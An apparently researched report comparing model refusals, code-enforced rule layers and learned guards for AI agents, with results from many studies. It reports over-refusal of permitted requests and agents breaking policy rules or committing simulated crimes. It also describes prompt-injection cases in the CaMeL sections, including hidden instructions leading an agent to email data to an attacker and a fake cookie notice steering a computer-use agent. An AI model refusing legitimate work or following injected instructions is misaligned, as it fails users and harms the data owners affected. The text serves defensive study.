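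Changes in what users ask can have a large effect on a model's refusal rate. In the logs that Kireyev studied, the refusal rate of one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Kireyev attributes the rise to a change in the prompts.

The two-time test can distinguish the cases in the table because it uses the same requests each time and measures both error rates. But it can't show why the developer made a change. Better training data could reduce mistaken refusals even if nobody had complained. A developer could also change its policy to allow more. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that its moderation would prioritize "intellectual freedom", as Dai and colleagues note.

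Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, the share of pages about Israel's global image that GPT-4.1 refused rose from 20% to 60%, while negotiations over a ceasefire in Gaza were in the news. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication. Dai and colleagues raise the possibility that OpenAI was responding to these events, but they acknowledge that this is speculation, and timing is weak evidence of a cause. OpenAI announced neither change, and both happened without a new model name, so comparing named releases would have missed them.

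Refusals can also depend on where people use a model. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim. Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times on Anthropic's website but never through the company's API for developers. The model version was the same, so something else, such as the website's instructions to the model, must have caused the difference.

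Claude Opus 4.6 later rated the claim on the website without refusing. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 3 of 20 attempts in February 2026, while its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, refused in none of 20, a difference small enough to be chance. Scarso and colleagues found no public explanation from either company. Their study used only one contested claim, so it is better evidence of undisclosed changes than of a general decline in refusals.

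### When OpenAI cut refusals after complaints

OpenAI gave user complaints as a reason for reducing refusals in one release. Users had told the company that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, or sounded preachy. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) said the new version of ChatGPT's most-used model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals".

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help calculating an arrow's path over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant first explains at length that it can't help anyone hit a real target. GPT-5.3 Instant asks about the bow and arrow and starts on the physics.

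OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports how often the models avoided disallowed answers in deliberately difficult conversations. The table converts these scores to the rate at which the models gave disallowed answers.

| Type of content | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 7.0% | 7.4% | 13.4% |
| Self-harm | 12.6% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
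| Graphic violence | 11.1% | 14.8% | 21.9% |
| Violent crime | 3.8% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Nonviolent crime | 34.4% | 16.8% | 7.9% |
| Hate | 4.1% | 14.9% | 13.2% |
| Extremism | 0% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Biology | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Compared with GPT-5.2 Instant, the model produced nearly twice as much disallowed sexual content but less than half as much disallowed help with nonviolent crime. OpenAI acknowledges that the model got worse on sexual content and self-harm, but says the increases for graphic violence and violent crime have low statistical significance. It doesn't give the number of test conversations, so outsiders can't check the significance claim.

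OpenAI also says that the new model did better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant, but in a simple average of the eight categories it did slightly worse than both. OpenAI's ranking holds only if the average includes three other tests, in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health and related subjects.

The effect on actual users may be smaller than the table suggests. When OpenAI tested the model online before release, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. ChatGPT also has separate safeguards against disallowed sexual content.

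This is the clearest evidence that complaints can lead a developer to loosen refusals. It is much weaker evidence that the loosening caused the rise in disallowed sexual content, because the same release also changed the model's tone and its use of web search. OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate for either version, so the size of the intended improvement is unknown.

### What developers would need to disclose

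To show what changed, a developer would have to publish the results of a two-time test on both the old and new releases, and the number of cases. Weidener and colleagues want developers to report how well a model separates harmful requests from legitimate ones, because the refusal rate alone can mislead. In their test, Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of dual-use requests but also 92% of benign ones, while Grok 4.20 refused 82% of dual-use requests and only 3% of benign ones.

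Developers would also have to report results with and without their filters and standing instructions. For Claude Opus 4.7, this would show whether the new refusals came from the model itself or from those filters and instructions. A dated public log of every change, including those made without a new model name, would help outsiders interpret sudden shifts such as the one in GPT-4.1's refusals about Israel.

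The best way to identify the cause would be to train two versions of a model that differ only in the change made in response to complaints. OpenAI could compare GPT-5.3 Instant with a version trained without whatever it added to reduce refusals. If only the released version gave more disallowed sexual answers, that addition would be the likely cause. Training a second version costs money, but OpenAI has said that it tested individual changes separately before the GPT-4o update.

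That comparison would show what the change did, but not whether complaints prompted it. To help establish that, a developer would have to publish its reasons for the change and how many complaints it had previously received on each topic. If complaints drove the change, refusals should decrease most on the topics with the most complaints. This pattern wouldn't be conclusive either, because the model may also have made the most mistakes on those topics, and the developer might have fixed those mistakes even without complaints.

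## Rules and permissions enforced outside the model

A fixed rule layer doesn't learn or read what people write, so pressure has to affect it by some route other than retraining, ratings, conversation text or stored experience.

### The refund rule as code

When the shop's agent decides to give a refund, it writes a tool call that names an action and its arguments, such as the order number and $300. Code outside the model intercepts the call, looks up the order in the shop's records and checks the written conditions. If they all hold, the code passes the call to the payment system, which moves the money. Otherwise, the code returns an error.

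Baracaldo describes the standard design from computer security. An enforcement point intercepts every call, a decision point compares it with the rules, and a separate store holds the rules. The design works only if the agent cannot reach the payment system without going through the enforcement point.

The shop's rule could look like this:

```
allow refund(order, amount) only if
    order.customer = logged_in_customer
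    and days_since_purchase(order) ≤ 30
    and amount ≤ order.price_paid − order.already_refunded
    and (amount ≤ 500 or staff_approved(order, amount))
```

| Request | 30 days or less? | $500 or less? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 camera, bought 6 days ago | Yes | Yes | Refund runs |
| $300 camera, bought 49 days ago | No | Yes | Denied |
| $620 camera, bought 12 days ago | Yes | No | Denied unless staff approve it |

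The customer who wants $620 back after seven weeks fails two conditions, and staff approval would satisfy only one of them.

### Why asking again has no effect

The rule uses the order number, the amount, the customer's login, the shop's records and today's date, but not the conversation. The model may still agree to pay after many requests, but the code denies every payment. Only the date changes while the customer argues, and that makes the request even later.

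The model might still tell the customer that the money is on its way, because the code checks payments and not replies.

### What pressure can still reach

If the refund tool relied on the model for the purchase date, a customer could get a refund by persuading the model to enter a false one. The code therefore has to take the date from the shop's records.

Some facts, such as whether a camera arrived faulty, aren't in any record, so someone has to judge them. If the shop allows 90 days for cameras that arrived faulty, and the model makes that judgement and enters "faulty" as an argument, the exception is no more resistant to pressure than the model is, and a persistent customer may eventually get it.

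A customer can also pressure the person who approves large refunds. The code checks only whether an approval exists, not whether it was a good decision. The code can at least tie each approval to one order and one amount, so nobody can reuse it for a different refund.

Finally, complaints can lead a manager to loosen the rule itself. That would count as drift, but anyone could see it by reading the rule, whereas detecting a change in a model's refusals requires testing.

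### How much of a written policy can become code

Developers can only code rules that someone has stated. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Of these, 61% gave the agent no security or safety rules, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe" with no definition of the word.

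They then examined the policies for three agents and counted the requirements that ordinary code could enforce.

| Agent | Requirements that code could enforce |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 |
| All three | 93 of 126 (74%) |

The medical benchmark had no such policy, so the researchers generated one with language models. For the two policies that came with their benchmarks, the share was 59 of 69, or 86%. Most of the rest concerned matters such as tone, invented facts or common sense.

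Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple methods. Most often, the code compares a call's arguments with the records, for example to check that a customer owns the ticket they want to cancel. Others include a fixed confirmation step and a prewritten reply. The remaining five, all medical, depended on the order of actions or on where information could go.

Hong and colleagues measured the rule layer's effect by running the agents with and without it. The agent's instructions included the full policy in both cases. In the runs without the layer, the checks still recorded violations but did not block them.

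| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without the layer | Task success, without → with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |
| Medical records, with users trying to get a rule broken | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured |

The medical agent in this table had eight specific tools. When it had only two general tools for sending requests to the records system, violations rose to 39% in the ordinary test and 78% in the adversarial one. Limiting what the agent's tools could do therefore prevented some violations even without a rule layer.

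These rates may be somewhat too high. Some checks needed information that the original tools didn't ask for, such as a user's identity. If the agent couldn't supply it when asked, the researchers counted the run as unsafe, even though the action might have been allowed.

With the layer, no run broke a coded rule. This follows from the design and wasn't measured, since the layer blocks exactly the calls that the checks count as violations. An agent with no recorded violations could still have broken any of the rules the researchers didn't code. In the medical test, they coded 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements, partly because many of the others needed a medical expert to fill in details such as dosage units.

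Task success didn't fall in any of the comparisons. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o completed six more out of 50 and GPT-5 completed one more, so those gains could be due to chance. The in-car and medical gains in the table are unlikely to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and tries a permitted action, whereas an unblocked agent would have finished with the wrong result.

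### Rules with a machine-checked proof

A rule layer is itself software and can contain mistakes. To rule out one kind, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. LEANGUARD allows a call only if all of the following are true:

- At least one permit covers the action.
- Every requirement that applies to the action holds.
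- No prohibition applies.
- Every check runs without an error.

The last condition matters when information is missing. Suppose a rule allows a refund only if the order has no fraud warning. If the fraud records fail to load, careless code might find no warning and allow the refund, whereas LEANGUARD denies it.

Rules can also refer to earlier events. A rule might require the agent to look up an order before changing it, or to exchange each order at most once. LEANGUARD records an action before sending it, so an agent that gets no reply can't repeat a single-use action while the first attempt is still pending.

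A language model drafted the rules from policies written in English, and the researchers corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. The researchers then proved that, for every possible history of events, the program allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. Lean checks the proof once, when the developers build the policy, so individual calls don't need new proofs.

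The proof doesn't show that the rules match the English policy. It would still be valid if someone had typed 300 days instead of 30. It also assumes that the records are accurate and that every important call goes through LEANGUARD.

Sankar and colleagues tested the system with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, giving each model 278 customer-service tasks with simulated customers. In one version, an agent whose call was denied received only a notice that the call had not run. In another, the notice also identified the broken rule and gave a hint about what to do.

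| | No rule layer | Bare denials | Denials with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations that a language-model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, or 2%. The true number could be higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had confirmed each action. The agents without a rule layer made hundreds of other calls that broke a rule, but those failed or changed nothing.

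The judge compared the conversations with the full English policy, so it could flag conduct that the coded rules didn't cover. The researchers examined the 88 conversations it flagged in the version with explanations and found that some of the flags were mistaken. Others concerned rules that nobody had coded, such as not handing a customer to a human agent too early.

A smaller group came from faulty confirmations. In the experiment, another model stood in for the screen on which a customer would approve an action, and it sometimes recorded the approval incorrectly, in one example leaving out the customer's payment limit. In such cases, LEANGUARD correctly applied its rules to an inaccurate record.

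Bare denials probably reduced task success, while the drop with explained denials was small enough to be chance. Explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 because agents repeated denied calls less often. But even with explanations, agents met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5% with bare denials.

Most of the drop in success came from retail, where the rate fell by 7.9 percentage points even with explanations. One possible reason is a rule that let agents modify each retail order only once, which was stricter than the original policy.

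The researchers also tested LEANGUARD against attacks. It cut the success rate of direct attacks, which came from the user, from 57.9% to 5.9%. For attacks hidden in content the agent read, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents in this test had permission only to read data, and their success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required any changes, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The drop in ordinary task success therefore depended heavily on whether the permissions suited the work.

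LEANGUARD allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's replies, such as a false statement about the company's policy.

### CaMeL and the origin of data

The refund rule checks an action against the shop's records. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, also checks where the data behind the action came from. It is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read.

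Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to refund the order named in a customer's return form, and the form contains a hidden instruction to email out the customer list. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model sees the employee's request but not the form. It writes a short program that reads the form, extracts the order number and refunds that order.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the form and returns an order number.
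3. The program's interpreter labels that number as coming from the customer's form. Anything calculated from the number gets the same label.
4. Before the refund runs, written policies check the labels. One might require that the account receiving the money comes from the shop's own records.

The planning model never reads the hidden instruction, so the instruction can't add an email to the program. The instruction might still make the second model return the wrong order number, and the labels help with that only if a policy covers the case.

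CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. If the customer talked to the agent directly, the planning model would read every plea and could write a program that grants the late refund. CaMeL's policies would therefore need to include the 30-day condition to withstand a persistent customer.

Separating the two models makes some tasks harder, because the planning model has to write code for information it hasn't seen. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, CaMeL solved 77%, compared with 84% for an agent with no defense, according to Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) in *Guardrails Between Agents*.

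Other teams' results suggest that the loss depends greatly on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) compares figures from CaMeL's own evaluation with those for a newer design. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed 1.4% of the travel tasks and the newer design 64.3%. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 74.3% and the newer design 68.6%.

*SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival system and compares it with an adapted version of CaMeL. The adapted CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. The comparison may favor the rival, since its developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test.

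*CapLite* (2026) also reports that CaMeL uses more computation, at 93,700 tokens per task compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. The paper's own defense, also called CapLite, used 17,100 and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. Three less restrictive defenses completed more tasks but let through 214 to 676 attacks each, compared with 20 of 13,935 for CaMeL and none for CapLite.

Much of CaMeL's protection can depend on its written policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

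Stronger models seem to lose less task success under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams of agents on industrial tasks, with no data policies. CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a security gap between agents. In one test, an agent read a database that contained a hidden instruction and passed a summary to a second agent, which sends messages. The second agent's planning model treated the summary as part of a trusted request, and the agent emailed the data to the attacker, even though each agent was using CaMeL correctly on its own. The researchers closed the gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels. This lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and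 by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

On a second benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without these defenses, although attacks designed specifically for it might have succeeded.

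Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect this way, because each step depends on what appears next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches in advance for what might appear, such as a cookie notice. The best version kept 57% of a leading model's performance. An attacker still couldn't add a step, but a fake cookie notice could trick the agent into taking a branch that suited the attacker.

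Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole program before any of it runs. If the shop required an identity check before every refund, their system could find a path through the program that skips the check and send the program back to the planning model for correction. CaMeL alone would catch the problem only at the refund, after the earlier steps had run.

### Punishing agents or blocking the action

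A company could also let an agent act and penalize it afterwards. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated town of ten agents, all using xAI's Grok model. The agents could work, vote and talk, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. The table gives the number of crimes in five runs of each version.

| Enforcement | Crimes |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
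| Penalties, with reports proven about as often as such crimes lead to prompt legal action in New South Wales, Australia | 267 |
| Penalties, with every valid report proven from a signed record | 260 |
| Code that refuses the four crime tools | 0 |

The zero is again a consequence of the design, since a refused call can't become a crime. The agents still made 37 attempts.

Penalties had little chance to work in these runs because agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime and seldom did. In a follow-up that let them report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. Even so, the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, instructed to provoke conflict, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties.

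The penalties may also have been too weak. The researchers estimated that an act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was at most about 70 points, so intimidation still brought a net gain on average. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a heavier or more certain penalty would fail. It also used only one model, and two of the researchers designed the signed-record system it tested.

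Blocking has to cover every harmful action. In one run of an earlier experiment, the code limited how much agents could use intimidation, and they turned to punching once they reached the limit.

The effectiveness of external rules also depends on who runs the code. In the last experiment, the agents belonged to three organizations, one of which hosted the rule layer. There were no crimes while the host was honest, but when it secretly skipped the checks for its own agents, they committed 71. The host also rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. When each organization checked every action itself, the same cheating produced no crimes or false convictions.

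## When fixed rules do better than learned guardrails, and what they cost

The $500 payment limit holds up against any argument because the shop can state it exactly and the code only compares two numbers. Much of what people want guardrails to prevent is harder to state. Whether medical advice is harmful depends on what it means, who receives it and what other medicines that person takes, and nobody can list every dangerous combination in advance.

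### What no guard can do perfectly

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a limit on guards that inspect a model's output before anyone uses it. If the model can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide, for any text, whether the policy forbids it. That requirement is obvious, because a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm. It is less obvious that some exactly worded policies have no such algorithm.

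No guard can always judge correctly whether a program breaks the rule "never output a program that would delete the customer database". In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Suppose a program deletes nothing, and someone adds a last line that deletes the database. The new program deletes the database only if the original one finishes, so a guard that always judged such programs correctly could also tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

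For a policy like this, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. This limit applies to both written rules and trained models, so a better model can't remove it.

Code that controls access to the database avoids the problem because it blocks a deletion when the program attempts it, without having to predict what the program will do. Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of control can be perfect if someone has specified the forbidden actions and the code can detect and stop every action. But if the harm is in text that the program outputs, the code has to evaluate the text, and the same problem returns.

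The theorem doesn't show that guardrails work badly in practice. Real models have a maximum output length, so their possible outputs are finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, though it may be impractical to build. The theorem also sets no minimum on the average error rate, because a guard's infinitely many mistakes could all be on texts that almost never occur.

It also does not settle the medical example, because nobody has defined "harmful medical advice" precisely enough to ask whether an algorithm could recognize it. For policies that no guard can enforce exactly, Amer and colleagues recommend stating which errors are tolerable and how often, for a given kind of use and kind of attacker.

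### Which agent policies code can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies similar reasoning to agents. One example is an assistant that sends emails and payments under three policies:

- Never transfer more than a set total to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user withdraws access.
- Never email personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list.

Code can enforce the spending limit by keeping a running total and the withdrawal of access by storing a flag. It can also check the approved list, but deciding whether an email contains personal information requires a judge, which can make mistakes.

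Ray proves that code which checks each action before it runs can enforce a policy perfectly only if every violation happens at a definite step that the code can detect. "The agent must eventually confirm every payment" doesn't qualify, because a missing confirmation might still arrive. The code also can't take back a payment that has already gone out. A shop could instead require the agent to confirm each payment before making the next one, which code can enforce.

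The shop could also simplify the policy on personal information by forbidding email to anyone who isn't on the list. Code could enforce that exactly, but it would also block harmless messages to new customers. A vague policy can often be turned into a fixed rule this way, but the rule will block some legitimate work.

Relying on a learned judge can also make an agent less useful. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes without a gate and with two gates that each used a model to judge the agent's actions. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. The stricter gate reduced successful attacks to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell to 18.0%. The more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and barely affected task success, but 30 attacks still succeeded, which may not be a real improvement.

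In a separate test, Ray set the blocking thresholds of 23 judges to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, and every judge blocked everything. This is probably due more to the small sample than to the quality of the judges, because each threshold was based on only 17 or 18 prohibited examples, and this type of guarantee needs at least 19 for a 5% limit.

### The same policies under different learned guards

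*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of learned enforcement on the same policies, which covered matters such as spending limits, forbidden hours and access to other people's records. Half of the 1,374 test episodes contained a violation. Some episodes came from scenario groups also used for training, and the rest came from new groups. The table gives results for the familiar groups first, then for the new ones.

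| Enforcement | Violating episodes that got through | Permitted episodes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't see the policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Frozen guard, GPT-6-luna | 16.6% / 13.8% | 15.1% / 19.1% |
| Frozen guard, Clef-Flash | 13.5% / 10.5% | 12.2% / 13.2% |
| Frozen guard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% / 14.5% | 5.2% / 6.6% |
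| Frozen guard, PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% / 28.3% | 2.8% / 0.7% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B after ten rounds of training | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

Writing the policy into the prompt prevented most violations. The trained guard did better still, but training roughly doubled or tripled its false alarms. The comparison isn't entirely even, because an agent with the policy in its prompt can change its plan, while the separate guards could only accept or reject calls that another agent had already proposed. The guards also differ in size and false-alarm rate.

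Code can easily recognize many of these violations, such as a transfer above $500. The researchers had written executable checks for the policies and kept only test cases that those checks could decide. A complete rule layer might therefore have stopped nearly all the violations if the necessary information was available before each action, but Shang and colleagues didn't test one. They say complete checks can be used directly where they exist, and they intend the trained guard for policies that nobody has turned into code. But because of how they chose the test cases, their results don't show how well the guard handles policies that can't be coded.

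A simpler fixed rule, a list of approved tools, would have caught none of the violations in the test, because every one used a tool that the agent was allowed to use. The rules have to check amounts, records and times as well.

Learned guards also have trouble with policies that contain many interacting rules. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with written policies of about 20 rules each and asked which rules the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right rules 54.0% of the time when the rules were independent. Its accuracy fell to 35.3% when some rules changed the effect of others, and to 12.9% when the policies also used unfamiliar, invented concepts. An answer with one wrong rule counted as entirely wrong, so these figures overstate how often a guard would wrongly allow or block something.

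### Legitimate work that rules block

Advertisers use keyword lists to keep their ads away from stories about violence or disasters, but these lists also block suitable stories. According to AdExchanger, a study by Reuters and the measurement company IAS found that keyword blocking had removed ads from more than half of the Reuters stories that were suitable for advertising. An article about a film shoot would have lost its ads because its web address contained the word "shot".

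Sports coverage has the same problem, since many blocklists include "strike", "shoot" and "attack". The publisher Reach told The Media Leader that brands' keyword blocking had misidentified 45% of its coverage of the Euro 2024 final. Publishers lose revenue when this happens, so they have an interest in publicizing it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a measurement closer to AI safety, from filtering documents about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. In the last phase of training, a keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Having a trained classifier review the flagged documents reduced that to 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared about 47% of the flagged documents, though some of those decisions may have been wrong.

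The over-blocking did little damage in this case, because even the model trained with the stricter filter showed no loss of general ability. Losing a harmless training document matters much less than refusing a customer's legitimate request.

Learned guardrails can react to individual words too. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a machine-learning moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch. It blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people. It also let through up to 94% of hateful messages on some test sets, and caught all of them only when the researchers added slurs.

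Better training can reduce false alarms on harmless prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a guard called Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.62% of those with three, while another guard flagged none. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a guard that wrongly flagged only 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which use words such as "kill" in innocent ways.

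### Writing the rules and keeping them current

A keyword list needs careful checking before it is usable. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, collected about 20,000 terms for a guardrail on educational chatbots. Matching messages against the full list would cause too many false alarms, so the researchers ranked the terms by how strongly each one indicates harm:

score = odds that a harmful message contains the term / odds that a harmless message contains it

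Adding 1 to each count prevents rare terms from causing a division by zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slur appears in 99 of 1,000 harmful messages and 9 of 1,000 harmless ones. Its score is (100/902) / (10/992), or about 11. If "kill" appears in 199 harmful messages and 99 harmless ones, its score is only 2.2, even though it appears in more harmful messages than the slur. The highest-scoring terms form the list for severe content. The guardrail checks messages for the remaining terms only after a trained classifier has assessed the context.

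Rules can also conflict or never apply. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go both up and down, no algorithm can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Algorithms can check this for a simpler rule language in which totals only rise, which is enough to express spending limits and withdrawn permissions. A more flexible rule language can therefore make mistakes harder to find.

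The upkeep that rules need depends partly on whether they list forbidden or allowed actions. A list of forbidden actions needs updating when attackers find new methods. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested rules of this kind, which look for dangerous patterns in an agent's commands. Adding handwritten rules raised accuracy on unfamiliar cases from 48% to 56%, while language models used as judges reached 84% to 85%.

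The new rules made no difference in categories where the danger depends on intent. A legitimate command that sends usage statistics to a server can look the same as one that sends stolen data, so a pattern that blocks one also blocks the other.

The refund rule lists what is allowed and denies everything else, so it doesn't need an update for each new trick. But it does need one when the business changes, even if nobody attacks the rule. If the shop starts selling annual subscriptions and the code counts the 30 days from the first payment, the rule will deny refunds on every renewal, even when the shop's policy allows them.

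### Gaps that stay open

Attackers can exploit a gap in a fixed rule until someone edits the rule. For example, a limit of $500 per refund doesn't stop a fraudster who makes many smaller claims. A daily limit for each customer would close that gap, but a fraudster with several accounts could get around it.

The size of the gap depends on what the agent does. Yang later tested a layer of 174 rules in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026). The rules missed about 6% of prohibited actions in two collections of test cases, one of which the developers had used to tune them. They missed 52.9% in a third collection, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules weren't designed for. No attacker was adapting to the rules in this test, so a determined one could probably get more prohibited actions past them.

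### Ten harmful actions a day

Suppose agents at a large company attempt 10 harmful actions a day. A fixed rule stops all of the 70% it covers, so 3 get through. A learned guard misses 8%, roughly the rate of the trained guard in AgentPolicyForge, so an average of 0.8 get through. If the company can use only one, the learned guard is better unless drift raises its miss rate above 30%.

Using both is even better if their misses are independent. The learned guard then misses 8% of the 3 actions the rule doesn't cover, so 0.24 get through each day, or about one every four days. But actions that are hard to describe in a rule may also be hard for a model to recognize. The table keeps the learned guard's overall miss rate at 8% and varies where its misses fall.

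| Miss rate where the rule applies | Miss rate where it doesn't | Harmful actions that pass both each day |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 0% | 0 |
| 8% | 8% | 0.24 |
| 2.9% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 0% | 26.7% | 0.80 |

In the last row, the rule stops nothing that the learned guard would have missed.

Yang measured this overlap on 560 prohibited actions. When one language-model judge missed an action, another judge also missed it 49% of the time, but the rule layer missed it only 12% of the time, close to its overall miss rate of 13.4%. These results are consistent with rules and judges missing actions independently, but the sample was too small to establish this, and the evidence was weaker for the cloud tasks.

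If the same pattern held at the company, adding a weak rule could be better than adding a second strong learned guard. Two learned guards that each miss 8% of harmful actions would together let through about 0.39 a day if the second missed 49% of what the first missed. One guard and the rule would together let through 0.24 a day, even though the rule alone misses nearly four times as many harmful actions as either guard.

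The rule also limits the damage from drift. If the learned guard's miss rate rose to 40% on every kind of action, 4 harmful actions a day would get past it, but only 1.2 would get past both the guard and the rule. Even if the guard blocked nothing, the rule would hold the total to 3. This works only if the learned guard can't overrule the rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends this arrangement for agents that improve themselves, with a fixed check that can reject what a model has approved and that the model can't overrule.

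That limit of 3 holds only if attackers don't change their methods. If they learn what the rule misses and switch entirely to those actions, all 10 get past it. The rule's effective miss rate rises from 30% to 100%, but the rule itself hasn't changed, so this is evasion rather than drift. The learned guard would still stop 9.2 of the 10 if it misses 8% of those actions, but only about 7.3 in the table's worst case.

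### Adding the false alarms

Guards used together also combine their false alarms, because either one can block a permitted action. Suppose the company's agents attempt 1,000 permitted actions a day. The rule wrongly blocks 0.5% of them and the learned guard wrongly blocks 3%. If both types of error are independent, the totals are:

| Guardrail | Harmful actions that pass | Permitted actions blocked |
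|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 3 | 5 |
| Learned guard only | 0.8 | 30 |
| Both | 0.24 | about 35 |

Adding the learned guard to the rule stops 2.76 more harmful actions and blocks about 30 more permitted ones, so it is worthwhile if one harmful action does the company more harm than about 11 false alarms. Adding the rule to the learned guard stops 0.56 more harmful actions and blocks about 5 more permitted ones, which lowers that threshold to about 9 false alarms. If the rule misses every harmful action that the learned guard misses, adding it only produces more false alarms, at least until the learned guard drifts.

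The first paper on Yang's system, *AgentTrust* (2026), measured a similar trade-off. In one test, adding a language-model judge to the rules cut the miss rate from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised the false-alarm rate from 2.1% to 4.8%. In another, the false-alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. The judge often lacked information about the project that would have shown that an action was safe.

Running a language-model judge on every action also takes time and money. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) settles most decisions with faster checks, including a small trained classifier, and sends only 3.1% to the judge.

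### Choosing between them

The choice depends first on whether someone can state the rule exactly and whether reliable records contain the facts needed to apply it. The shop's payment system records the price and the purchase date, but not whether a message is abusive.

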